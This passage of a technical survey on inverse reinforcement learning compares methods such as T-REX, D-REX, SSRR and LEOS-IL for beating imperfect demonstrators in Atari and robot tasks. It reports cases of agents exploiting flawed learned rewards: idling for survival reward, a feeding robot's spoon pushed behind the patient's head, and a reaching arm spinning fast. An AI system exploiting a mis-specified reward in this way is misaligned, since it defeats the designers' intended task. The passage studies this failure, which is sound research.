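Ranked demonstrations are even further from random comparisons. With a linear reward, the 11 pairs of neighbours among 12 ranked games imply the other 55 pairs, because adding the inequalities for neighbours gives the inequality for any pair further apart. Those 55 therefore remove no more candidates. If all 66 pairs were random, the ranking would leave one wrong reward in $2^{66}$, or about 74 billion billion. But with two features, the 66 dividing lines cut the circle of candidates into at most 132 arcs, one for each possible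 ranking, so a ranking typically leaves about 1% of the candidates.

Real demonstrations may narrow the reward down less than that. T-REX's robot demonstrations came from successive versions of one learning program. Demonstrations ranked next to each other probably differed in similar ways, so many of the comparisons would rule out the same candidate rewards. Cutting games into snippets produces comparisons that the ranking of whole games doesn't imply, but many of their labels are wrong. Brown, Goo and Niekum acknowledge that drawing comparisons at random is infeasible in practice. Their method adds noise to a cloned policy to produce a wide variety of ranked behaviour.

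### Guarantees that rely on other knowledge

A learner can also outperform its demonstrator without comparisons. The proof in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2008) relies instead on knowing the sign of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. Flipping the bad features makes all the true weights non-negative, and they can then be scaled to add up to 1.

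Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an opponent then chooses the weights that make the agent look worst against the demonstrator. If $\Phi_E$ is the demonstrator's feature counts, the value of the game is

$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_w \; w^\top(\Phi_\pi - \Phi_E),$$

where the agent may also choose at random between several policies. The opponent puts all the weight on the feature where the agent gains least, so v\* is the largest gain that the agent can achieve on every feature at once. It is never negative, because the agent can always match the demonstrator. The theorem guarantees, with high probability, a return of at least the demonstrator's plus v\*, minus an error that shrinks with more demonstrations and computation. The worst-case bound asks for a lot of data. With three features, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, it takes about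 96,000 demonstrations to keep the error to 3 points on a scale from −100 to 100, even if there are no other sources of error.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and kept leaving the road. The agent drove at medium speed, hit no cars and stayed on the road, but an agent given no demonstrations did the same, so all the useful information had come from the signs of the features. A second demonstrator drove at top speed with 1.1 collisions per second, and the agent drove just as fast with 0.5. The theorem does not guarantee an improvement in this second case, because the demonstrator's speed was already at its maximum.

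When the sign of a feature is unknown, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative, so that any gain on one is a loss on the other. If this applies to every feature, v\* is zero and the agent can do no better than imitate the demonstrator. A ranking can sometimes supply the missing signs by showing which features are associated with better behaviour, provided that the demonstrations differ enough in those features.

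Later work applies the same reasoning to individual demonstrations instead of their average. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues) aims for behaviour that is unambiguously better than every human demonstration. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) proves that a run which matches or beats a demonstration on every cost feature has no higher total cost under any non-negative weights. In a simulated moon landing, the features might be the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation. A run that improves on both is better however the demonstrator weighs them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a run, or that any single run can match every demonstration. If one demonstrator lands accurately but rotates quickly, and another rotates slowly but lands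 off target, it may be impossible for one run to match the first's accuracy and the second's slow rotation.

Beating the demonstrator can be easier with several demonstrators if their faults differ. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* that when teachers' linear rewards are random variations on a common one, matching the teachers' feature counts gives a policy that is approximately optimal for the common reward. This works because the random differences average out, so it does not correct a fault that all the teachers share.

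*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a declared upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum, and needs neither signs nor a ranking. A reward remains a candidate only if every demonstrator stays within their limit under it, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of candidates but not enlarge it. The true reward always remains in the set if the limits are correct, but the method may exclude it if any limit is too low.

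Kim and colleagues' first guarantee bounds how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any remaining candidate reward. The bound is small when some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal and their declared limits are low. The second guarantee holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, but the demonstrators must together rule out every reward under which the truly optimal policy would do badly. This is possible only if some of the declared limits are nearly exact. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, which gives up the guarantee.

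They also criticise rankings, constructing cases in which a ranking-based method keeps a fixed error while the bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small. A strict ranking is also impossible when demonstrators are equally good at different things. They tested their method on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. With one demonstrator, the optimal route's return under the learned reward was on average 0.389 below the best possible under that reward. With 20 demonstrators the gap was 0.043, while for a maximum entropy method it stayed at about 0.55. These figures measure the learned reward, not the performance of an agent trained on it.

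That difference matters because a constant reward, which fits any demonstrator, would score zero, the best possible value, on the same measure and satisfy both theorems. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues pick the candidate reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be much worse, which amounts to adding a comparison.

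## D-REX and SSRR, which make the ranking by adding noise

T-REX needs either a judge to rank the demonstrations or a learner that improves steadily enough for a program to rank them by time. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, the paper that proves Theorem 1, also presents a method that needs neither. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX) clones the demonstrator, runs the clone with a growing share of random actions, and assumes that runs with more random actions are worse. If this assumption holds, a program can produce any number of ranked runs without anyone comparing them.

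### How D-REX works

1. The program trains a clone on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. The clone plays with a noise level ε. At each decision it follows its own policy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random.
3. The program repeats this at several noise levels and labels every run as better than every run with more noise. It does not compare runs with the same noise level.
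4. It trains a reward model on these labels, as in T-REX.
5. A new agent learns from scratch by maximising the modelled reward.

D-REX starts by cloning the demonstrator, so it needs a record of the demonstrator's actions, whereas T-REX can learn from video alone. Brown, Goo and Niekum suggest that a method such as BCO, which estimates the actions, could remove this requirement, but they did not test this.

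For each Atari game, D-REX used ten demonstrations and five noise levels: 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and either 2% or 1% (the paper gives both figures). Twenty runs at each level make 100 runs, which form 4,000 pairs with different noise levels. D-REX cut 40,000 pairs of snippets from these, using T-REX's pairing rule. For the simulated robots, it used 20 noise levels, from 0% to 95%, with five runs each. It discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 30 percentage points, which made training more stable.

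The method relies on noise changing how often each feature of play occurs. In Breakout, noise should make broken bricks rarer and lost balls more common, so the reward model can learn to reward the bricks and penalise the losses. If a feature is equally common at every noise level, it probably has nothing to do with the reward, and the model can ignore it. But noise also makes the demonstrator's bad habits rarer. If a player always waits in the left corner, the clone spends less time there as noise rises, and the reward model can't distinguish this habit from skill using the ranking alone.

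Thousands of these comparisons can also carry less information than their number suggests. Take a task with a single decision and a linear reward. At noise level ε, the expected feature counts are a mixture of the clone's and those of random play, so for two levels ε₁ < ε₂ the difference is

$$\Phi_{\epsilon_1} - \Phi_{\epsilon_2} = (\epsilon_2 - \epsilon_1)\,(\Phi_{\text{clone}} - \Phi_{\text{random}}).$$

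The program learns only that the clone beats random play, whichever two noise levels it compares, so each comparison rules out the same half of the candidate rewards. It can learn more from longer tasks, because noise also changes which screens the player reaches.

Kim and colleagues' counterexample to rankings is a task of this kind, with a choice between three actions. They argue that it also applies to D-REX, because D-REX uses the same loss once it has a ranking. That follows only if a noisy clone can produce the comparisons in their example.

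### Demonstrations of doing nothing

For D-REX on Atari, Brown, Goo and Niekum also recorded four 500-step runs per game in which the player did nothing, and ranked them below everything else. Without these runs, the reward model often gave a small positive reward for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it indefinitely.

Ranking idleness last is a human judgment, though it takes almost no time to make. The team acknowledge that it puts some domain knowledge into the reward, and that doing nothing may be the best policy in very risky tasks. D-REX on Atari needs no comparisons between demonstrations, but it relies on someone knowing that the game rewards activity.

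### Does more noise mean worse play?

To test the assumption, Brown, Goo and Niekum measured the clone's average return at each noise level in seven Atari games and on two simulated robots. With little noise, the clone scored about as well as the average demonstration, and its return fell almost steadily to the level of random play as the noise increased. Each average covers five runs for the robots and 20 for the games, but D-REX labels individual runs, so a lucky run with more noise can still rank below a worse run with less noise.

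The assumption also fails slightly near zero noise, because a clone without noise often gets stuck in Atari games. In Breakout, for example, it may lose the ball and never launch a new one. A few random actions improve play in such cases, so the team used a little noise on Atari instead of none.

They also give a simplified calculation. Suppose that each screen has one best action and that the clone picks it with probability β. If there are |A| possible actions, the noisy clone makes a mistake with probability

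$$p_\epsilon = (1-\beta)(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|} \approx 1 - \beta(1-\epsilon),$$

where the approximation assumes many actions. A clone that is right 60% of the time makes about 400 mistakes in 1,000 decisions without noise, 700 with 50% noise and nearly 1,000 when all its actions are random. The exact formula also shows when the assumption fails: if the clone picks the best action less often than a random player would, or less than one time in 18 with 18 actions, adding noise reduces the number of mistakes.

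This calculation treats β as the same on every screen and each mistake as independent of the others. It also counts mistakes instead of points. In Breakout, a wrong move while the ball is rising usually does no harm, but a wrong move as the ball reaches the paddle can lose a life.

To allow for compounding errors, Brown, Goo and Niekum add a bound based on the same T² reasoning that applies to ordinary cloning:

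$$J(\pi_{\text{clone},\epsilon}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\,(1-\beta(1-\epsilon)).$$

If J is the return, as elsewhere in their paper, the inequality is trivially true, because no policy has a higher return than the optimal one. If J is a cost, the inequality makes sense as an upper bound on the extra cost of playing with noise. This bound rises with ε, and the team conclude that the gap to the expert grows too, but the gap need not grow just because its upper bound does. The bound is also extremely loose. For the clone in the example, at 50% noise, it allows 700,000 mistakes in a run of 1,000 decisions. The assumption therefore rests mainly on the measured curves, which cover only nine tasks.

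### Results on robots and Atari games

The demonstrations came from partly trained programs, as in T-REX. Brown, Goo and Niekum trained three agents per task on the learned reward and reported the best agent's average over 20 plays. The last column shows the constant-reward control, which they ran only on Atari.

| Task | Demonstrations, average (best) | Clone | GAIL | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
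| Hopper | 1,029 (1,168) | 944 | 2,700 | 2,072 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 (188) | −116 | 85 | 973 | not tested |
| BeamRider | 1,524 (2,216) | 1,269 | 1,778 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 (59) | 29.8 | 0.3 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 (134) | 83.4 | 62.4 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 (14) | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 770 (850) | 1,014 | 738 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 (720) | 530 | 554 | 801 | 1 |
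| Space Invaders | 539 (930) | 427 | 365 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. In the five games other than Pong and Space Invaders, even the worst of the agent's 20 plays scored higher than the demonstrator's best. Brown, Goo and Niekum report an average gain of 39% over the best demonstration across the Atari games, excluding Q\*bert because of the loophole there. That average includes a 168% loss on Pong, but a percentage change means little when scores can be negative. Without Pong, the average gain is 81%, and BeamRider accounts for more than half of it.

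D-REX was less successful on Hopper than it appears. Its agent's scores had a standard deviation of 1,574 points, much more than its 904-point lead over the best demonstration. GAIL, an imitation method that uses no ranking, scored higher and varied less.

In Pong, the demonstrator won by about four points on average and the clone by nine, but the D-REX agent lost by nearly ten. The reward model's output did depend mostly on the ball and the paddles, which are the relevant parts of the screen. The agent may have failed because, as in T-REX, it never loses reward and so earns more the longer a game lasts. Among noisy runs, lasting longer usually means playing better, but a player who is much better than the opponent wins quickly and earns less than one who keeps the game close.

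For the other games, Brown, Goo and Niekum tested the reward models on play by agents trained for longer than the demonstrator. In most tasks, the predicted returns correlated fairly strongly with the true ones. In Seaquest, the lowest predicted reward went to a screen one frame before a shark hit the submarine, so the model had learned to detect imminent collisions. In Q\*bert, the team could not make sense of which parts of the screen the model responded to.

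### What the constant reward shows about Atari

An agent trained on the constant reward, which contains no information from the demonstrations, still beat the best demonstration in BeamRider, Breakout and Q\*bert. An agent could therefore have achieved half of D-REX's six Atari wins just by trying to stay alive. In Q\*bert, even the clone beat the best demonstration.

The result also depends on how good the demonstrator is. The same agents also beat T-REX's weaker demonstrations in Pong and Space Invaders. An experimenter can therefore make almost any reward seem to extrapolate by choosing a weak enough demonstrator.

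A stricter test requires the agent to beat both the best demonstration and the constant reward. D-REX still passes in six of the seven games, but by less. Its lead in BeamRider falls from 226% over the demonstrator to 29% over the constant reward, and its lead in Breakout falls from 61% to 38%. In Seaquest and Space Invaders, the best demonstration scores higher than the constant reward, and D-REX beats it by only 11% and 21%. These leads come from the best of three runs, so some might disappear if the experiment were repeated.

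Enduro provides the strongest evidence for the learned reward. The agent beat the best demonstration by 85%, while the constant reward, which an agent can collect while idling, scored zero. But the four recordings of doing nothing train the reward model to penalize idling. The paper has no control that combines a constant reward with a penalty for idling, which would have shown how much the noisy runs added. Atari scores can show that an agent beat its demonstrator, but they are weak evidence that its reward model extrapolated unless the experiment also rules out survival as the explanation.

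The robot tests have a similar weakness. By default, a Hopper run ends when the robot falls, and the robot can't stand still, so any constant positive reward teaches it to hop forward. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay pointed this out when they tested D-REX a year later. If GAIL's learned reward was mostly positive, this may explain why it did so well on Hopper.

### What D-REX saves compared with T-REX

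D-REX saves little work, because one careful judge could make the ranking it replaces in under an hour, and it may reduce performance. D-REX had better demonstrations than T-REX in all seven games on which both were tested, but T-REX scored higher in four of them: Breakout (221 to 95), Enduro (587 to 248), Pong and Q\*bert. D-REX scored higher in BeamRider, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm for the same number of frames, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

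However, those T-REX scores rely on a perfect ranking by true score. With the Mechanical Turk workers' labels, T-REX scored below D-REX in Enduro and Pong. Ranking by added noise therefore looks like a good substitute for unreliable judges, but not for reliable ones. It also works when the demonstrations are too similar to rank, or when there is only one demonstration.

### Fitting a curve to the noise

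Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, objected that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and ignores their size. They considered three runs with increasing noise and total rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. With r₁ and r₃ fixed, the part of the D-REX loss that depends on r₂ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} - \log\frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}.$$

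Moving r₂ towards r₁ reduces the second term and increases the first, and by symmetry the sum is smallest at the midpoint, r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. If the noise-free run has a total of 10 and the fully random run 0, the middle run should get 5, whether its noise level is 50% or 1%.

The proof assumes the three totals can vary independently. In practice, they come from a reward model that scores screens, and a run with 1% noise contains nearly the same screens as a run with none, so their totals can't differ much. But the loss still pushes the totals towards even spacing, which matters if real performance drops suddenly at some noise level.

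Chen and colleagues found that it often does. They trained agents with three reinforcement learning algorithms on five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, then added noise. An S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, fitted the decline very well:

$$\sigma(\epsilon) = \frac{c}{1+\exp(-k(\epsilon - x_0))} + y_0.$$

Here x₀ sets where the drop happens, k sets how sudden it is, and c and y₀ set the range. The average R², the share of the variation that the curve explains, was 0.996, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. The Atari fits are weak evidence, because a curve with four adjustable parameters will almost always fit five noise levels closely. The robot tests are more convincing because they used 20 levels. However, all these agents had finished training, and a poor demonstrator's clone may decline differently.

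Their own method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates the curve and trains on it. It begins with adversarial IRL (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that produces a policy and a rough reward function from the demonstrations. The program adds noise to this policy at 21 levels, scores every run with the rough reward, and fits a sigmoid to the scores. It then trains a new reward model so that the total reward of each run matches the height of the curve at that run's noise level:

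$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_t \hat r_\theta(o_t,a_t) - \sigma(\epsilon)\right)^2\right].$$

The reward model is now trained to match a number instead of an order, so if the curve is flat around 1% noise, the model learns that this much noise does little damage. But the curve's accuracy depends on the rough reward. AIRL learns to separate the demonstrations from the current agent's play, and its scores for other kinds of play, such as very noisy runs, can be unreliable. Chen and colleagues therefore also added noise to the agent's actions during AIRL training, and called this variant Noisy-AIRL.

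### Did the curve or the data make the difference?

The abstract gives a correlation with the true reward of about 0.95 for SSRR and 0.75 for earlier work. Chen and colleagues also trained both methods on the same noisy runs, from three sources, which shows where the gain came from:

| Robot | Clone: D-REX | Clone: SSRR | AIRL: D-REX | AIRL: SSRR | Noisy-AIRL: D-REX | Noisy-AIRL: SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
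| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.917 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.335 | 0.615 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

Fitting the curve made almost no difference on the cloned runs that D-REX normally uses. The source of the runs mattered far more on Hopper, where D-REX's correlation rose from about zero to 0.88 with runs from Noisy-AIRL. The curve helped a lot only on Ant, and only with runs from AIRL or Noisy-AIRL.

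The 0.75 figure favors D-REX because it includes the Hopper result with AIRL runs. D-REX averages 0.48 with its own cloned runs on all three robots. Chen and colleagues switched off the rule that ends a Hopper or Ant run when the robot falls, to rule out the survival shortcut. D-REX's near-zero correlation on Hopper without that rule suggests that its earlier success there may have been partly due to survival.

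The better rewards led to better agents. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, the best demonstrations scored 1,085, 1,253 and 1,202. Agents trained with D-REX scored 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185, while those trained with SSRR scored 2,853, 3,298 and 3,944, about three times the demonstrator's average. Both methods beat the best demonstration on every robot, including Ant, where T-REX had failed with 40 demonstrations. However, for each method, Chen and colleagues learned five rewards and trained the agent on the one that correlated best with the true reward, which is possible only when the true reward is known.

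### A table-tennis robot

Chen and colleagues also tried SSRR on a real robot arm that plays a topspin stroke in table tennis. Team members guided the arm by hand through five slow strokes that put little spin on the ball and only narrowly got it over the net. A machine fed the balls, and two cameras tracked them. The team could not use random speed commands at the joints on a real arm, so they added smooth random disturbances at nine strengths.

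The learned policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations. The paper also claims 40% more topspin, but the ball's downward acceleration, which it uses to measure spin, rose by only 14%, from 319 to 364 pixels per second squared. That acceleration includes gravity and drag, so the spin may have risen by more. The only result that rose by 40% is SSRR's learned reward.

These averages come from ten successful strokes. The policy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for a policy trained with AIRL. This is still one of the few cases in which a learned reward led a physical robot to outperform a human demonstrator. The person would probably have played better with a bat, though, because guiding a heavy robot arm by hand is awkward.

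### Other ways to produce bad play

A year later, in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), the same team listed two drawbacks of adding noise. First, random actions do damage only if they come at important moments, so the same noise level can ruin one run and leave another almost untouched. Second, random play is often not the worst possible. A simulated cheetah that moves at random stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backwards scores lower, but noise rarely makes it run backwards.

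They tried three other ways to make a series of worsening policies: giving AIRL fewer demonstrations, giving it smaller networks, or penalising large network weights more heavily. Each level of quality needs its own AIRL training run, so the compute required grows with the number of levels. The rest of the method is the same as in SSRR.

| How the bad play arises | HalfCheetah, correlation | HalfCheetah, agent's score | Ant, correlation | Ant, agent's score |
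|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Heavier weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Noise (SSRR, from 2020) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

The best demonstrations scored 1,246 on HalfCheetah and 1,559 on Ant. On HalfCheetah, two of the alternatives easily beat both the demonstrator and SSRR, although the SSRR score comes from the earlier experiment with different demonstrations. On Ant, all three did worse than the average demonstration.

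These results also cast doubt on correlation as a measure of a learned reward. With fewer demonstrations, the HalfCheetah reward correlated with the true reward almost exactly as well as SSRR's did, but the agent trained on it scored a fifth as much. On Ant, a reward with a correlation of 0.941 produced an agent no better than a reward with a correlation of 0.741 did. Chen and colleagues did not find the cause of the failures on Ant, but they noticed that the weight penalty had not worked as intended there, since AIRL's policy performed well with a penalty of 1 or 100 and acted randomly with a penalty of 10. The assumption that each step makes play worse can therefore fail for these methods too, and more badly than for noise.

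D-REX and T-REX share a pairing rule that teaches the reward model that early screens are worth the least. This is a problem in games against an opponent, because a losing position should be worth less than an opening one, as *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) points out. Their method keeps D-REX's noise but compares whole runs. It also requires the final moment of a won game to score higher than any opening position, and the final moment of a lost game to score lower. They tested it on capture-the-flag with simulated and real boats.

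Crowley and colleagues then remove every pair in which the noisier run had the better score or result, which directly fixes D-REX's wrong labels. They report that SPLASH significantly outperformed earlier methods. But SPLASH requires someone to define a score and a condition for winning, and D-REX was designed to work without either. They started from D-REX rather than SSRR because SSRR relies on AIRL, which takes a lot of compute and tends to do poorly on complex tasks, and on a sigmoid chosen in advance, which may bias the result.

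### Demonstrators of mixed skill

D-REX creates differences in quality artificially, but a dataset from several people already contains them. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises D-REX for treating all demonstrations as equally good and for assuming that noise always makes performance worse, which may not hold in complex tasks. Its method, LEOS-IL, uses the differences between demonstrators instead of a ranking.

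The method assumes that every recorded decision comes from either a good policy or a poor one, and that demonstrators differ only in how often they follow the good one. The program first trains a network to predict which demonstrator made each decision. If 90% of Anna's decisions are good and 10% of Ben's are, a decision that looks typical of Anna is probably good. These percentages are unknown at first, so the program starts with random estimates and alternates between scoring the decisions and re-estimating the percentages.

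This sorts the decisions into two groups but does not show which is the good one, so an expert has to check a few decisions. The team used five checks in their main tests and found that one worked about as well. An agent then learns by reinforcement learning, with the scores as its reward. Meanwhile, the program keeps updating the scoring network on the agent's own play, so the reward changes during training, whereas in D-REX it stays fixed.

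The team tested this with six simulated demonstrators that mixed decisions from a fully trained program and an early version of it. The share of good decisions ranged from 10% to 90% in one test and from 5% to 15% in a harder one.

| Robot | Poor policy | Good policy | LEOS-IL, 10% to 90% good | LEOS-IL, 5% to 15% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 6,766 | 6,085 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 15,948 | 8,751 | 7,335 |
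| Swimmer | 42 | 340 | 305 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 5,639 | 3,959 | 2,962 |

In the easier test, LEOS-IL scored at least twice as high as the other methods trained without labels showing which decisions were good, and about as high as GAIL trained on the good decisions alone. The results with 5% to 15% good decisions are more impressive, because most of the data came from the poor policy, but the agent never matched the good policy. LEOS-IL finds the best behaviour in a mixed set of recordings, whereas D-REX is meant to do better than any behaviour in the recordings. The experiments did not include D-REX, so they don't show which method would do better on the same data.

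The simulated demonstrators also fit the method's assumptions exactly, since they all share one good policy and one poor one, whereas real people make different mistakes. The program needs a rough estimate of how much of the data is good, because it keeps a fixed share of the top-scoring decisions as examples. In the tests, the team set this share to the true proportion of good decisions. On Ant, where 10% of the decisions were good, keeping 20% cut the agent's score from 5,932 to 1,757, while keeping 5% barely lowered it, so it is much safer to guess too low than too high.

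## Correct rankings that teach the wrong reward

T-REX and D-REX both train on some wrong labels, because a good game has bad stretches and a noisy run can be lucky. But even correct labels can teach the wrong reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on only correct comparisons. The models ranked more than 90% of new pairs correctly, but the policies trained on them mostly failed at the task.

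The team attribute this to causal confusion, in which the reward model predicts the labels from features that accompany success but don't cause it. For example, if the paddle happened to stay on the left in a dataset's better Breakout games, a reward for keeping left would fit the ranking as well as a reward for breaking bricks. An agent that maximised the reward for keeping left would stay there and lose the ball.

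### Accurate models and failed policies

Tien and colleagues used simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The reward model receives measurements such as positions, joint angles and forces instead of pixels.

The runs came from an expert policy trained on the true reward. As in D-REX, the team replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, but they labelled each pair by true return instead of noise level. Comparing every pair in sets of 40, 120 and 324 runs gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. They tested on 1,770 pairs from another 60 runs.

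The largest set has almost eight times as many labels as the full 2018 Atari schedule. But those labels amount to a single ranking of 324 runs, which a judge who made no mistakes could produce with about 2,400 well-chosen comparisons. From the smallest set to the largest, the number of labels grows 67-fold, while the number of runs grows only eightfold.

The table shows results with the largest set, averaged over three training runs.

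| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward earned by the first policy | Learned reward earned by the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that in all three tasks the agent earned more of the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. Its poor performance therefore came from the learned reward itself rather than from a failure of reinforcement learning to maximise it. The agent also performed far worse than the best demonstrations in its training data, which included undisturbed runs by the expert.

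### A spoon behind the head

The true reward in Feeding includes a penalty for the distance between spoon and mouth. Let d be the spoon's position along a line through the patient's head, with d negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. Without its other terms, the true reward is −|d|. The reward model instead learned something close to d, which keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth.

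In front of the face, d is never positive, so −|d| and d are the same number. For any run that stays there,

$$\sum_t -|d_t| = \sum_t d_t.$$

The two rewards therefore predict the same probability for every comparison between such runs, so they have the same loss. Both give −20 to a spoon 20 centimetres in front of the mouth and −5 to one 5 centimetres in front. They differ only behind the head. The true reward gives −10 to a spoon 10 centimetres past the mouth, while the learned reward gives it +10, which is more than it gives for reaching the mouth.

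Few if any of the recorded runs went behind the head, because successful feeding approaches from the front. Pairs of front-facing runs cannot distinguish the two rewards, however many there are. A few pairs that could would not stand out in the test, because the model already got about 42 of the 1,770 pairs wrong.

In Reacher, fast rotation happened to go with slightly higher reward in the training runs, so the model learned a small positive weight on speed. The weight hardly mattered on those runs, and the model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But the policy trained on this reward folded its arm and spun far faster than anything in the data. If each unit of speed adds 0.01 to the reward, for example, a speed of 5 adds only 0.05, but a speed of 500 adds 5, which can outweigh everything else.

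This is why high test accuracy doesn't meet the condition of Theorem 1, which requires a limit on the largest error anywhere. Accuracy measures how often the learned reward correctly orders runs like those in the training set, but a policy that maximises this reward tends to go where it is most overestimated.

### What made the confusion better or worse

In Reacher, irrelevant inputs caused much of the policy's poor performance. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the force applied, and removing joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs improved the policy drastically. Its performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs that remained. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading input there, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, is one the model needs.

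Leaving out relevant measurements was also harmful. When the team hid the food from the reward model in Feeding, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. So the reward model may need information that the agent doesn't. This makes it risky to hide parts of the screen to prevent shortcuts, as the T-REX experiments did with the oxygen meter in Seaquest.

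In Itch Scratching, the model's inputs included every measurement needed to determine whether the robot was scratching, but the model never learned to combine them. More data and a larger network did not help. Performance improved greatly once the team added an input that directly recorded a successful scratch, but this requires someone to know in advance what the reward should depend on.

In one test, a simulated judge followed the Bradley-Terry model and so sometimes chose the worse of two similar runs, which made just under 3% of the labels wrong. The reward model trained on these labels was at least as accurate on test pairs as one trained on perfect labels, but the policy trained on it did far worse. With this kind of noise, adding more comparisons seemed to make the policy even worse.

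Larger reward networks gave mixed results. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards on a scale where 0 means they are equivalent. A larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the recorded runs (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the states that agents reached during reinforcement learning (0.71 against 0.60).

Feeding, which had the largest dataset, was the only task where policies improved steadily as the network grew. This may explain why the policy whose reward model saw everything succeeded 97% of the time in the experiment on hidden food but 60% of the time in the main experiment. The paper doesn't comment on the difference, but a measurement reported for both experiments suggests that the better result came from a larger network. The fault in Feeding may therefore be largely fixable, which makes Reacher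 and Itch Scratching the stronger evidence.

More comparisons helped in Feeding too, where success rose from 6% with the smallest set to 44% and then 60%. In Itch Scratching, success never passed about 1%. In Reacher, it rose only from 4% to 10%, and the average true return fell from −13 to −43 even though test accuracy improved from 93.9% to 96.6%.

HalfCheetah, the running robot from the T-REX and D-REX experiments, was an exception. With 780 comparisons, the reward model overrated the policy trained on its rewards. With 7,140, it scored that policy and the expert about equally, and with 52,326 it correctly scored the expert much higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to HalfCheetah's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the model's inputs. HalfCheetah is therefore an easy test of reward extrapolation, and success on it is weak evidence that a method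 will extrapolate on other tasks.

### Testing a reward by optimising it

Brown and colleagues had tested T-REX by comparing predicted and true returns on play that was better than the demonstrations. This is harder than ranking more runs of the same quality, but it can still miss a fault like the one in Reacher, because an agent trained on the true reward doesn't fold its arm and spin. That behaviour appears only after an agent has optimised the learned reward.

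Tien and colleagues checked whether the reward model scores the policy trained on it above one trained on the true reward, but nobody has the second policy in a real application. A person could instead compare a run by the new policy with the best demonstration. If they prefer the demonstration but the model scores the new run higher, that one comparison shows that the reward has failed to extrapolate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly warns that a reward model's accuracy on benchmark pairs may mislead when the language model being trained produces outputs that differ substantially from those pairs.

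Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, reproduced causal confusion in a more controlled experiment. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always the same colour in each task's training data. When the team swapped the colours, accuracy fell from 98% to 54% for picking up the cube and from 100% to 83% for placing it in a bin. With camera images as input, accuracy on a pulling task fell from 100% to 5%, so the model was almost always choosing by colour.

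Increasing the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task raised the standard model's accuracy on the swapped picking task only from 57% to 69%. The team built the correlation into the data on purpose, so these figures show how badly a model can fail but don't measure how often such failures will happen.

### Comparisons on the new policy's behaviour

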